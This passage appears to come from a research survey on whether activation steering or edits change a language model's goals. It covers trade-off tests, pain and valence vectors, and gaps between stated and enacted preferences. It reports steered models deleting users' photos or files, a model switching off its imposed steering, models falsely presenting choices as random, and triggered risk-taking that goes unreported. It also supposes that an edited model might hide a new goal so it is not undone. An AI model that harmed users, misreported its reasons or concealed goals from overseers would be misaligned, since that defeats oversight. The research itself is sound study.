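Doubling the gem's value moves the point of indifference from four extra steps to eight. Adding randomness leaves it at four but flattens the curve around it. An experimenter who tested only eight extra steps would see choices of the gem rise from 2% to 27% (last column), and could mistake a more random agent for one that values the gem more. Testing fewer extra steps as well would distinguish the two, because the more random agent also passes up the gem more often when it takes no extra steps to reach.

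Both effects occur in brains. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* notes that electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in comparing options, can either bias or disrupt an animal's choices. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, a weak current made monkeys' choices between two offers more variable without changing how much they valued either offer. This happened only when the current was on during the second offer, when the monkeys could compare the two. Their error rates and reaction times stayed the same, so they probably hadn't just lost interest.

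The logistic model is exact for a language model that answers with a single token. The network gives every possible token a raw score, or logit, and the odds of one answer over another depend only on the difference between their logits, divided by the sampling temperature. Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that economists use the same formula to infer people's preferences from their choices, with value in place of the logits and τ in place of the temperature. An experimenter with an open model can therefore read the strength of a preference from one forward pass.

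However, the logits may not reflect a stable preference. Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on choices between investments. The models ranked the investments consistently, but moving an option within the menu, or adding a third option that was clearly worse, could change how strongly they preferred one to another. Such changes alter the choice only when the model is close to indifferent, which is where a trade-off test takes its measurement. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) similarly reports that the prices it inferred from models' choices varied with the prompt, and that smaller models often depended heavily on the order of the options. An experimenter should therefore use the same menus before and after an edit, with the options in every order.

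Under those conditions, the method can detect a real change. When Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model towards preset levels of risk aversion, its choices very closely matched those levels.

A shifted curve also doesn't show which option's value changed. Gilg and colleagues controlled a model's choice between two tasks by adding their preference vector to one and subtracting it from the other. When they steered only one of two harmless tasks, subtracting the vector could still control the choice completely, but adding it made the model only slightly more likely to choose that task. Much of the effect of steering both tasks may therefore have come from making one less attractive. If an edit is meant to make an agent value a gem more, the experimenter should also check that the agent values the door as much as before, by having it choose between the door and something other than the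 gem.

### From cold lizards to stipulated pain

Trade-off tests come from research on animals. In the 1980s and 1990s, Michel Cabanac and his colleagues set animals' motives against each other, for example by making lizards choose between a comfortable temperature and tastier food. Other researchers tested whether hermit crabs would trade off avoiding electric shocks against other needs. Marian Dawkins measured what hens would give up for things they might need, using the economist's demand curve, which shows how much of something people buy as its price rises.

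In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to nine language models. The model had to choose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. The researchers told it that its goal was to get as many points as possible, but that choosing 3 would also cause a momentary feeling of pain, whose intensity they varied from 1 to 10. Without the pain, each of the nine models chose 3 in all 50 runs.

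The researchers fitted a logistic curve to each model's choices:

$$P(\text{chooses 3}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 x)}}, \qquad x_{\text{switch}} = -\frac{\beta_0}{\beta_1}$$

Here *x* is the level of pain, and the switch point is the point of indifference. With invented coefficients of β₀ = 6 and β₁ = −1.5, the model would switch at a pain level of 4.

On the numerical scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly chose 3 when the pain was mild and mostly avoided 3 once the pain passed some level. Each extra level of pain multiplied Claude 3.5 Sonnet's odds of choosing 3 by 0.06. For Llama 3.1 8B the factor was 0.90, which was just statistically significant, but the effect was so small that it hardly counts as a trade-off. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain at every level, so if they have switch points, these must lie below the range that Keeling and colleagues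 tested.

When the researchers described the pain in words, Command R+ gave up points to avoid "extremely intense" pain but not "excruciating" pain. Claude 3 Opus refused to play in more than three quarters of runs with "extremely intense" pain, sometimes explaining that it would not engage with self-harm. The researchers counted these refusals as giving up points, but the refusals look more like effects of safety training than a choice to give up points to avoid pain.

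The experimenters could not check whether any model felt anything. Keeling and colleagues suggest that a model may represent how strongly pain motivates people without being motivated by pain. Such a model would be predicting what a person would do in the game, so an edit could move the switch point by changing how the model represents people.

### Steering that ends before the choice

Researchers can avoid relying on a description of pain by changing the model's internal state directly. Berg and Kaiser did this with a steering vector for valence, meaning how good or bad a state is. They averaged the activations for short passages about positive states, such as contentment and relief, and subtracted the average for passages about negative states, such as dread and frustration. They then removed the directions along which neutral passages varied most.

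In each session, a model visited two zones with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. It visited each one six times and wrote a few sentences about every visit. The researchers steered the model whenever it was reading or writing about one of the zones, but not the other. Then they switched the steering off and asked which zone it would continue in. They measured the choice margin:

$$m = \log p_S - \log p_U$$

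where *p*ₛ and *p*ᵤ are the probabilities of naming the steered and the unsteered zone. A positive margin favours the steered zone.

Positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone, and negative steering made it less likely. But steering also changed what the model wrote. Under negative steering, it described one zone as having flickering lights and an oppressive silence, and reading that description might make a model avoid the zone without any lasting internal effect. To measure the effect of the text alone, Berg and Kaiser had the model reread the same transcript without steering, and its choice still depended on the original steering dose.

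The rest of the effect must come from what the model stored. As a language model reads, it saves some intermediate results for each token in the KV cache and uses them to produce later tokens. Increasing the dose moved the margin further when the model used its original cache than when it used a cache rebuilt by rereading the text without steering.

A second design isolated this hidden-state effect better. The model wrote all the passages without steering, and the researchers steered it only while it reread the passages about one zone, so the text was the same in every condition. In one session, positive steering increased the margin from 1.78 to 3.53, which raised the probability of the steered zone (relative to the other) from 86% to 97%. The model named the same zone both times, so its answer alone would not have shown the effect.

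All of the seven models except Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B showed a robust hidden-state effect. The full dose was large, at 30% of the activations' typical size in OLMo-2-32B and 70% in Mistral-Small-24B. But Berg and Kaiser also tried weaker doses in three models, and could still detect the effect in those models at one thirty-second of full strength, or about 1% of the typical size in OLMo.

Random directions of the same length had much smaller effects, which averaged close to zero. The researchers also built vectors for indoor against outdoor, large against small, and fast against slow. In the five models with a robust effect, these vectors moved the choice less than valence did. Some made the model avoid the steered zone whether the researchers added or subtracted them, which suggests a general preference against disturbance. Of all the vectors, valence showed the clearest pattern of moving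 the choice one way when added and the other way when subtracted.

Berg and Kaiser also asked which zone the model would rather avoid, to check whether steering just made it more likely to say the zone's name. If so, steering would have made the name a more likely answer to both questions. Instead, the effect reversed in every model that had shown an effect on the original question. When they reversed the sign of the effect on the avoidance question and averaged it with the effect on the original, the valence direction had a larger effect than any of the 24 random directions in all seven models. In Qwen3-32B, though, that result came entirely from the avoidance question.

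Steering could also have changed what the models remembered about the zones. When asked to repeat the first passage about a zone word for word, five models did about as well with steering as without it, but Gemma and Mistral did worse at high doses. Even without written descriptions, when each visit consisted only of the zone's name and an empty reply, the hidden-state effect was larger than that of any of the 24 random directions in every model except Gemma.

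### A better zone or a new goal

The edit changed which zone the model favoured, but it may have done so by changing the model's belief about the zone rather than its goal. Berg and Kaiser rewrote the passages so that a person called Maya visited the zones. Steering Maya's visits changed the model's own choice about as much as steering its own visits did, with ratios of 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 in the three models tested. The model also predicted that Sam, who had never visited either zone, would prefer the zone with positive steering.

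If the model had simply acquired the goal of reaching Zone K7, Sam would have no reason to share that goal. The results fit better with the model now treating Zone K7 as a good place for anyone. A model that always prefers good places would then choose Zone K7 without any change of goal.

The model also gave up nothing by choosing one zone over the other. Another version of the test could pair the zone the model favours with a task it dislikes, using scores like those of Gilg and colleagues to set how much the model has to give up. Berg and Kaiser suggest extending the design to choices between tasks.

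In their comparison of training stages, the same valence vector had little effect on choices in the base version of OLMo-2-32B, before the model learned to act as an assistant. The effect grew mainly during direct preference optimization, a stage in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Yet the valence vectors from the different stages pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities above 0.995. Training seems to have changed how the model uses this direction more than the direction itself, so finding a vector for "good" in a network doesn't show that the network will pursue whatever the vector marks as good.

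### Removing an imposed state

Berg and Kaiser also gave OLMo-2-32B a way to end the steering. After two steered turns, they told the model that they had cleared an "adjustment" and gave it one tool to apply the adjustment and another to reset it. They did not say what the adjustment did. From the second of eight rounds on, they reimposed the steering unless the model used a tool to change it.

| Steering in place | Turns on which the model removed it |
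|---|---|
| Negative, full dose | About 35% |
| Negative, half dose | About 21% |
| Positive | 4–5% |
| Random directions | About 7% |

The model removed negative steering far more often than it removed an equally strong random disturbance, and it did so more often at the higher dose. Sometimes it removed the steering in the same reply where it denied having experiences. But it didn't seek out positive steering much. At the full positive dose, it applied the adjustment at the first opportunity in 13.5% of conversations, compared with 10% without steering, a difference that could easily be chance.

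The model could remove the steering by writing one line of text, so these rates show which states it tends to end, but not how much it would give up to end them. The experiment also doesn't separate the two channels, because the model could have read its own gloomier replies and removed the steering in response to them. Berg and Kaiser ran the experiment on only one model, so it isn't clear how general the result is.

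### Buttons that harm the user

A more severe test offers the system relief that also causes harm. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) built a vector by contrasting sentences about physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive pain with sentences about fear, anger, harmless bodily sensations and other controls. They then used the vector to steer three Qwen 2.5 models, with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, while offering them a choice between two buttons. One button was said to relieve the model's pain and usually did some harm as well, while the other did nothing. The models had first been fine-tuned to stop them from answering only that an AI has no feelings.

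These are the 32-billion-parameter model's first choices:

| What the relief button also did | No steering | Random vector | Pain vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.4% | 80.7% | 55.7% |
| Made the model's next answer worse | 0.7% | 18.8% | 25.0% |
| Deleted the user's files | 0.0% | 21.0% | 30.2% |
| Zapped the user | 1.5% | 33.9% | 52.2% |
| Deleted another model | 0.5% | 26.7% | 53.7% |
| Deleted photos of the user's children | 0.0% | 15.3% | 54.7% |

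In the first version of the paper, from September 2026, Tagliabue and colleagues concluded that the models were accepting harms in exchange for relief. In every condition with a harm, the model pressed the button more often under the pain vector than under the random one. They also compared a button that removed the steering with one that was only described as removing it. After deleting the photos once, the model pressed the button again in 23.8% of trials if the steering had stopped and in 93.6% if it had not. This resembles how patients ask for more painkillers after a placebo than after a real drug.

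But a model whose goal is relief should press the relief button most often when pressing has no downside and less often as the harm grows, and the table doesn't show that pattern. Under the pain vector, the model pressed about as often when pressing meant losing the photos as when it had no downside, and less than half as often when pressing only made the answer worse. Even when pressing had no downside, the model pressed less often than it did without steering.

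The difference between real and false relief has another explanation. Without steering, the model almost never pressed a harmful button. Once the working button removed the vector, the model should have returned to that baseline whether or not it had wanted relief. In the latest version of the paper, Tagliabue and colleagues accept that the difference depends on whether the steering is on, not on relief.

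### The control without relief

The decisive control, in later experiments, was to remove the promise of relief, so that pressing the harmful button gained the model nothing. The alternative was an inert switch or something harmless, such as turning on a lamp or deleting a spam folder. Models that chose the harmful button in at most 5% of trials without steering chose it in 51 to 94% with steering, depending on the options. When the alternative was turning on a lamp, the steered 32-billion-parameter model still deleted the user's photos in 83% of trials and its own weights in 88%.

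The choice model makes the problem clearer if we add a weight *w* for how much the cost matters:

$$P(\text{harmful button}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v - wc)/\tau}}$$

Here *v* is the value of what the button offers and *c* is the harm it does. A desire for relief would raise *v*, but a button that offers nothing has *v* = 0, so such a desire couldn't make the model press it. A smaller *w* could still lead the model to press it. Tagliabue and colleagues therefore read the result more as a sign that steering disrupted how the model avoids harm than as an attempt to escape pain. The model could still recall facts, so the steering hadn't simply broken the model.

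A smaller *w* doesn't fully explain the steered model's choices. If harm stopped mattering altogether, the model should choose a lamp and the user's photos about equally often. It chose the photos in 83% of trials, so something must also pull it towards the harmful button. When the researchers asked which button was better and which was worse, the steered model named the harmful one both times on 52% of prompts. That looks more like a pull towards naming the button than a judgement about its value. Berg and Kaiser's valence vector passed the equivalent test, because its effect reversed when they asked which zone to avoid.

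The order of the buttons also mattered. When the alternative was an inert switch, the steered model deleted the photos in 95% of trials if the delete button came first. The average over both orders was 75%, so the figure must have been about 55% when the delete button came second. At half the dose, most choices were close to those of the unsteered model. At one and a half times the dose, the order effect reversed, and the model deleted the photos in 40% of trials when the delete button came first and 71% when it came second. An effect that appears only in such a narrow range of doses is weak evidence of what the model values.

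Sadness and fear vectors help show how specific the effect is to pain. The sadness vector also made the model choose harm over an inert switch, but when the alternative was a lamp, the model deleted the photos in only 10% of trials. The fear vector had a much weaker effect throughout. So the pain vector has an effect that not every unpleasant direction shares, even if it doesn't create a desire for relief.

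Tagliabue and colleagues also repeated Berg and Kaiser's removal experiment with OLMo-2-32B. The model removed the pain vector on 2–5% of turns, compared with 7–9% for random directions. Two other models never used the reset tool in about 1,400 steered turns each, though they may have learned in training not to engage with questions about their own states. The researchers compare this passivity to the way animals stop trying to escape after shocks they couldn't avoid. Passivity might be a sign of pain, but it isn't evidence that the edit gave the model a goal of ending the pain.

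The same control is useful for any edit that seems to make a target more valuable. Suppose an agent would walk up to four extra steps for a gem and up to two for a coin. An edit that doubles the gem's value raises the gem's point of indifference to eight steps and leaves the coin's at two. An edit that halves the weight the agent gives each step also raises the gem's to eight, but it raises the coin's to four. An experimenter who measured only the gem's point of indifference couldn't tell the two edits apart. A worthless object would be another good check, because if the agent walks just as far for it, the gem's value doesn't explain the extra steps.

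### Costs that may not be costs to the system

A trade-off test measures value only if the system is really giving something up. The buttons didn't actually delete any photos, and the points in Keeling and colleagues' game had no use outside it. A model that treats the scene as fiction may choose whatever suits the story. An edit that changes the story's mood could then change the model's choice without changing what it would do with real files. Making the description more vivid doesn't solve this, because the model can treat that as fiction too.

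A better test makes the system give up something the unedited system already works to keep, or accept something it works to avoid. A language model might have to do a task that the unedited model reliably turns down when it has a choice. A maze agent might have to take extra steps, provided that the unedited agent takes the shorter of two routes to the same object. The experimenter can then measure the new target's value in units that have some meaning for the system, such as extra steps.

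The old target is a poor choice for what the system gives up, because a system whose goal had completely changed would no longer want it. If the edit had that effect on the maze mouse, the mouse would lose nothing by walking past real cheese to reach a marked spot. Passing up the cheese still shows that the mouse prefers the spot, but not how strongly it wants the spot. To measure that, the experimenter needs a third thing that the mouse wants equally before and after the edit.

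An agent that mistakes the new target for the old one should give up as much to reach it as it used to give up for the old one, so even a real sacrifice doesn't rule out a false belief. A sacrifice also doesn't show that the agent wants the target for its own sake. An agent that wants a key only to open a door may give up almost as much for the key as it would for what lies behind the door, but it should stop doing so if the experimenter leaves the door open.

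## Whether what the model says it wants matches what it does

Asking a language model what it is trying to achieve seems to be an easier test than making it give something up. Its answer is its stated goal, and the goal that best explains its choices is its enacted goal. An edit can change one, both or neither.

| What changes | What this supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Words and actions | The edit changed something that guides both, perhaps a goal | The edit works like an instruction, or has two unrelated effects |
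| Words only | The edit changed how the model describes itself | The model has a new goal but couldn't act on it in the test |
| Actions only | The model has a new goal that it can't or won't report | The edit created a habit or a local pull, or weakened the model's caution |
| Neither | The edit didn't change the goal | The dose was too low, or the tests were too insensitive |

### Steering words and risk-taking separately

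In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open models and measured both their behaviour and their self-reports. The behavioural tests were two gambling games from psychology. In one, the player decides how many cards to turn over when some carry losses, and in the other, how far to pump up a balloon that may burst. The self-report tests were a questionnaire about willingness to take risks and a general personality questionnaire. The researchers applied the same vector at the same layers and dose in every test and compared its effect with the effects of random directions. They counted an effect if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of the random directions.

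What the vector did depended on where it came from. The figures are median effects, in those standard deviations:

| Source of the vector | Behaviour | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-taking people | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| The model's own choices in a game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 6.2 | 33.4 (risk), 6.9 (personality) |

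Steering vectors derived from descriptions and profiles changed only what the models said. None had a meaningful effect on behaviour in 40 combinations of method, model and game. Someone who steered a model with such a vector and then gave it a questionnaire would conclude that it had become a risk-taker, even though it would still gamble as before.

Vectors from the model's own choices did the reverse. They kept only 7% of their effect in the other game, which suggests that they didn't give the model a new goal it couldn't report. If the model had come to like risk, it would probably have pumped the balloon further as well as turned over more cards.

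The instruction vectors changed both what the model said it wanted and what it did, so they came closest to a change of goal. But the instructions also told the model to turn over as many cards as possible, and a vector made from them could simply push the model towards large numbers. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed the directions for surface cues like this one, only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained.

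They then added two vectors at once, one that changed behaviour and one that changed self-report, and the model's reported and actual risk-taking moved together. When they reversed one vector, the two moved in opposite directions in 69–89% of combinations. So two separate edits can make a model's words and actions agree, and agreement after an edit doesn't show that a single goal produces both. In this study, though, an action was a single answer in a game, which the researchers measured by the answer's probability. An agent that works over many steps might behave differently.

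Prompts can also change what a model says about itself without changing what it does. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) told models to be agreeable. The models then rated themselves much more agreeable, but they were about as likely as before to give in to a user's opinion (*p* = 0.67).

### How the way of asking changes the result

The measured gap between words and actions also depends on which answers the experimenter allows. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared stated and revealed preferences in 24 language models. For stated preferences, the models chose between pairs of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. For revealed preferences, they chose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas that set these values against each other. Each method gave a ranking of the 16 values, and the researchers measured how well the two rankings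 agreed by Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of values and *dᵢ* is the difference between value *i*'s positions in the two rankings. Identical rankings score 1 and exactly reversed rankings score −1.

When the models had to pick a side every time, agreement between their stated and revealed preferences varied widely. The researchers then let them answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked about their stated preferences, and left those answers out of the ranking. Agreement rose in most models, and in Llama-3.1-405B it rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Presumably many of the forced answers had been close to arbitrary. But when the models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, agreement fell to around zero or below in many models. Some hardly ever took a side, so their revealed rankings were based on only a few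 choices.

An edit that only made a model more likely to say "it depends" could seem to make its words match its actions more or less closely. The experimenter should offer the same options before and after the edit, and report how often the model gives a neutral answer.

A correlation over many values is also a poor way to detect a change in one goal. Suppose a model's stated and revealed rankings of 16 values match perfectly, and then an edit moves the bottom value in the revealed ranking to the top without changing the stated ranking. That value moves 15 places and the other 15 move one place each, so the squared differences add up to 240 and ρ falls from 1 to 0.65. Most people would call that good agreement, although the value the model now puts first in its actions is the one it ranks last when asked. It is better to compare the target value's position in the two rankings.

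Mahajan and colleagues also tried to make each model's choices match its stated ranking of values by putting that ranking in its prompt before the dilemmas. A few small models became somewhat more consistent, but many models became less so, including all the Claude models. They point to an earlier study in which this kind of prompt improved agreement by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six. Sixteen values may be too many for a model to apply at once. A model can have its stated priorities in its prompt and still not follow them, so an edit that changes only what a model says about its priorities may have little effect on its choices.

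Measuring what a model does also needs care, because picking an outcome from a menu may be more like stating a preference than acting on one. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries. The resulting rankings predicted 94.4% of new choices. The models then wrote essays, translations and other texts for a competition whose sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the text won. Judges who didn't know the outcome preferred the text written for the higher-ranked one 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The models could do better work, since judges preferred the text written after a direct appeal for effort 76.8% of the time. An edit could therefore change which outcome a model picks from a menu without making the model work harder to bring that outcome about.

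Other work has found that models' stated preferences can match their behaviour. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how much they liked certain leisure activities, then asked them in a separate context to pick randomly between two activities for a user. In the GPT and Gemini models and some Claude models, the picks followed the stated preferences, but the models mostly presented the picks as random. So a model can accurately describe what it likes in general and still give a false explanation of a particular choice. Asking an edited model why it just did something may therefore produce a less accurate answer than asking what it generally prefers.

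### An injected state that models don't report

Tagliabue and colleagues' pain vector made models choose harmful buttons, so it can be used to test directly whether a model can report an edit that changes its actions. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, added the vector to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B while the models read and answered ordinary requests. In a new turn, the models were asked whether anything had changed and had to choose between pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character, and nothing. For comparison, each model also answered after rereading the same conversation with the vector removed, which left its altered words as the only clue.

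The two smaller models were tested in 36 combinations of model, wording and dose, with 120 trials in each. These include tests of one model with an adapter that removes its trained denial of feelings. In 35 of the combinations, the model never named pain. In the other, it named pain four times, compared with three times from the text alone. Qwen2.5-32B never named pain in 2,880 steered trials.

The models were asked the question after the steering had stopped, so Ferrara also ran trials with the vector on while they answered. At about the dose Tagliabue and colleagues had used, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of trials. At a higher dose, Llama named pain in 37.8% of trials, but under the same steering it also found pain in 38.3% of neutral passages written by someone else, including one about a kitchen table. The vector had affected everything the model wrote about emotions, so its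 answers were not evidence about its own state in particular.

The information was still inside the networks. A simple classifier could tell pain from sadness with 98–100% accuracy at the point where the report began, compared with 58–77% when only the altered text was available. After extra training, the models named the state correctly on every new task, even though the text was the same in all conditions. But this training taught them little about other states. A version of Qwen2.5-7B that had never trained on sadness called it pain every time.

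The vector still changed what the models did. As in Tagliabue and colleagues' experiments, the steered Qwen2.5-32B usually deleted a user's photos when it could have turned on a lamp instead.

"Pain" may be the wrong word for the state. When Llama completed sentences ending in "I feel:", the vector made it write words like "guilty" and "worthless" but never words for physical pain. A model in such a state might reasonably not choose "pain" from a list. But that can't explain why Qwen2.5-32B, without the adapter, answered in all 17,640 of its main reports that nothing had changed.

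This is a clear case of an edit that changes only actions. But the earlier experiments with these buttons suggest that the vector probably weakened the model's avoidance of harm and didn't give it a new goal. The result shows that a model's denial is weak evidence that an edit had no effect, but it doesn't show that models can't report a changed goal.

### Models that do notice or describe a change

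Some models can report some edits to their activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations, then added vectors for concepts such as dust or poetry. Claude Opus 4.1, now an older model, noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. A trial counted only if the model reported the injection before writing the concept's name, so it couldn't have inferred the concept from its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed there was one, and injecting the same vectors didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

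Another of Lindsey's experiments shows that an edit can make a model say it intended something it didn't choose to do. The experimenter put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply. Asked about it in the next turn, the model said it had been an accident. When the experimenter also added a vector for bread to the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional.

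Prompts strongly affect how often models report injections. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model detected 0.3% of injected concepts by default but 39.9% after reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. False alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. None of Ferrara's prompts included such a document, so it might be worth repeating the pain experiment with one.

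Reports about trained tendencies are closer to reports about goals. In a 2025 study led by Jan Betley, models trained only to choose risky or safe options later described themselves as risky or safe, although nothing in their training described them. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that this kind of training has much the same effect as adding one constant steering vector. A vector they trained only on the choices also made the model describe itself correctly.

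Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) extended this to a task with an explicit aim in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. They trained a model to get the other player in a conversation to say a secret word without saying it first, then asked the model which word it wanted the user to say. When they used a single steering vector instead of the training, 66% of answers pointed to the right word for "ring" and 61% for "spring".

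These results seem to conflict with those of Kocielnik and colleagues, who found that vectors from a model's own choices hardly affected how it described itself. One possible reason is that their vectors came from one game, while the risky and safe choices in the training data here covered many scenarios. Because those scenarios had only risk in common, the vector may have had to represent risk in general, which could then affect the model's words too. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

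A vector for risk could also make the model say "risky" even if the model has no information about itself. The experimenter could check this by asking the steered model to describe a stranger, as Ferrara did with the neutral passages. If the model calls the stranger risky too, its self-description is just a side effect of the vector.

Self-reports also seem less accurate when a tendency appears only in certain situations. Wang and colleagues trained a model to take risks only after a trigger phrase. The model did so almost perfectly but was poor at reporting that it had a trigger. If an edit gives an agent a goal that it pursues only in some settings, the agent may not mention that goal when asked in an ordinary conversation.

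### Does a changed goal require agreement?

The argument for requiring a model's statements to match its actions is that a goal should explain its choices in many situations, including how it answers questions. A model with a new goal should plan differently and, if it is honest and can foresee its own choices, describe those plans differently. If its answers stay the same, the edit may have affected only the part of the network that produces the actions.

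Whether a model's stated goal matches its behavior depends on whether the model has access to its own goal. A mouse has goals but can't report them. In Ferrara's experiment, a classifier could easily read information at the point where the model formed its answer, but the model didn't use it. Training also doesn't prepare a model for an internal edit, so its self-description may still reflect what it learned about itself before the edit.

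Developers also train many models to deny having feelings or goals. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a way around a model's refusal to report an injection. The experimenter starts the model's answer with a statement that it has detected an injected thought, then lets the model name the thought. This separates the ability to identify a concept from the willingness to report one. Removing the denial may not be enough to make a model's answers informative. With Ferrara's adapter and one of the wordings, Qwen2.5-7B reported an unemotional pattern in at least 90% of trials whether or not there was one.

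A model with a new goal might also have a reason to hide it. If the model expects people to undo the edit when they learn about the goal, it could serve that goal better by not disclosing it.

So agreement between the model's words and actions isn't necessary for a changed goal, and it isn't sufficient, since two separate vectors can produce it. When words and actions disagree, the actions should count for more, provided they come from tests with obstacles, new settings and real trade-offs, but the words can still help choose the next test. If an edited delivery agent goes to the wrong building and says that its usual customer has moved there, the experimenter should check for a false belief before concluding that the agent has a new destination.

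### Asking and acting in separate sessions

A model's stated goals and its behaviour can also agree because the model acts out what it has just written. An agent that has told a user it prefers trains may book a train to stay consistent with the conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues had found in earlier work that models' stated intentions matched their behaviour only when both were in the same session, so they kept the questionnaires and the games apart.

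A test of an edited agent could work like this:

1. Fix the edit and its dose using other tasks.
2. In one set of sessions, ask the agent what it would choose, with several wordings and with neutral answers allowed.
3. In a second set, with no text, notes or stored activations from the first, give it tasks where it has to make that choice.
4. In a third set, ask first and then give it the tasks.
5. Give the edited agent's answers to the unedited agent as if they were its own, then give it the same tasks.

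The experimenter should also run the first three sets with no edit and with random directions. Suppose an edit is meant to make a travel agent favour trains over flights, and the results are as follows (the figures are invented):

| Condition | Says it prefers trains | Books trains |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited, separate sessions | 20% | 22% |
| Edited, separate sessions | 75% | 30% |
| Edited, asked first | 75% | 68% |
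| Unedited, given the edited agent's answers | – | 64% |

In separate sessions, the edit raises train bookings by eight percentage points. After reading the same answers, the unedited agent books almost as many trains as the edited one, so most of the apparent change in behaviour comes from reading those answers. An experimenter who always asked before the booking task would see 75% and 68% and conclude that the edit had changed the agent's goal. If the edited agent had also booked trains in about 70% of the separate sessions, acting out an earlier answer couldn't explain those bookings.

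Separate sessions don't remove every effect of this kind. Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, so an edited agent may begin a task by writing that it prefers trains and then act on that statement. If the agent can do the task with and without written reasoning, the experimenter can compare the two. But an agent that always reasons in text may normally pursue a goal by writing it down and then following it, so an edit that works through the agent's written reasoning could still have changed its goal.

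## Comparing the edited agent with one retrained on the new objective

An edited agent is easier to judge when it can be compared with an agent that pursues the new target. The experimenter can use ordinary training to produce this second agent, called a retrained reference agent, by rewarding it for reaching the new target until it does so reliably. The experimenter then checks whether the edited agent makes the same choices as the reference agent in the same situations.

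The experimenter trains several reference agents, because even agents trained on the same reward will behave somewhat differently if they start from different random starting points. The experimenter then checks whether the edited agent differs from the reference agents more than they differ from one another.

### Measuring the distance between agents

Total variation distance is a simple measure of disagreement. For two policies π and ρ, averaged over a fixed set of *N* states, it is

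$$d(\pi, \rho) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s}\frac{1}{2}\sum_{a}\big|\pi(a \mid s) - \rho(a \mid s)\big|$$

The distance is 0 if the agents have the same action probabilities in every state, and 1 if they never choose the same action. Suppose that at a fork the edited agent goes left with probability 0.70, right with 0.20 and back with 0.10, while a retrained agent's probabilities are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The differences are 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, so the distance at the fork is half their sum, or 0.20.

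With *K* retrained agents, ρ₁ to ρ_K, the experimenter compares two averages:

$$D_{\text{edit}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} d(\pi_{\text{edit}}, \rho_k), \qquad D_{\text{spread}} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{j<k} d(\rho_j, \rho_k)$$

These figures are invented:

| Agents compared | Ordinary mazes | Held-out mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained agents with one another | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Edited agent with the retrained agents | 0.07 | 0.31 |
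| Unedited agent with the retrained agents | 0.40 | 0.38 |

In the ordinary mazes, the edit closed 0.33 of the 0.35 gap between the unedited agent and the usual spread, or 94%. In the held-out mazes, it closed 0.07 of 0.26, or 27%. The edited agent therefore acts almost like a retrained one in the mazes where the experimenter tuned the edit, but not in the held-out mazes.

The average distance between two agents depends heavily on which states are included. Every competent agent walks forward along a corridor, so if two agents disagree completely at one fork and agree on the other 19 squares, their average distance is only 0.05. It helps to report the forks separately.

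The average spread can also mislead when the retrained agents fall into groups. Suppose two of four retrained agents always pass a pillar on the left and the other two always pass it on the right. Their average distance from one another is 0.67. An edited agent that picks a side at random is 0.5 from each of them, so it seems typical, although none of the retrained agents chooses at random. The distance to the nearest other retrained agent would reveal the difference, because it is 0 for each of the four and 0.5 for the edited agent.

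With only a few retrained agents to compare against, the edited agent can also stand out by chance. Even if the edit had the same effect as retraining, the edited agent would differ most from the others one time in six in a comparison with five retrained agents. Reducing that chance to one in twenty takes 19 retrained agents, which is feasible for small maze networks but very expensive for large language models.

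The experimenter also has to decide where retraining starts. Starting from the unedited agent's weights preserves most of its habits, which makes the comparison fairer, but the old goal may survive, as it did in Brown and Young's agents. Retraining those weights may also damage other skills; *From Weights to Activations* notes that fine-tuning is often associated with catastrophic forgetting. Agents trained from scratch don't carry over the old goal, but they may differ from the edited agent in ways unrelated to the target. Comparing against both kinds would show how much the starting point matters.

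### Moving the target in the input

Another standard for comparison takes much less compute because it needs no training. The experimenter leaves the agent unedited and changes its input so that the old target actually appears in the new place, as the maze researchers did with real cheese. But an edit could reproduce the resulting behavior perfectly without changing the agent's goal.

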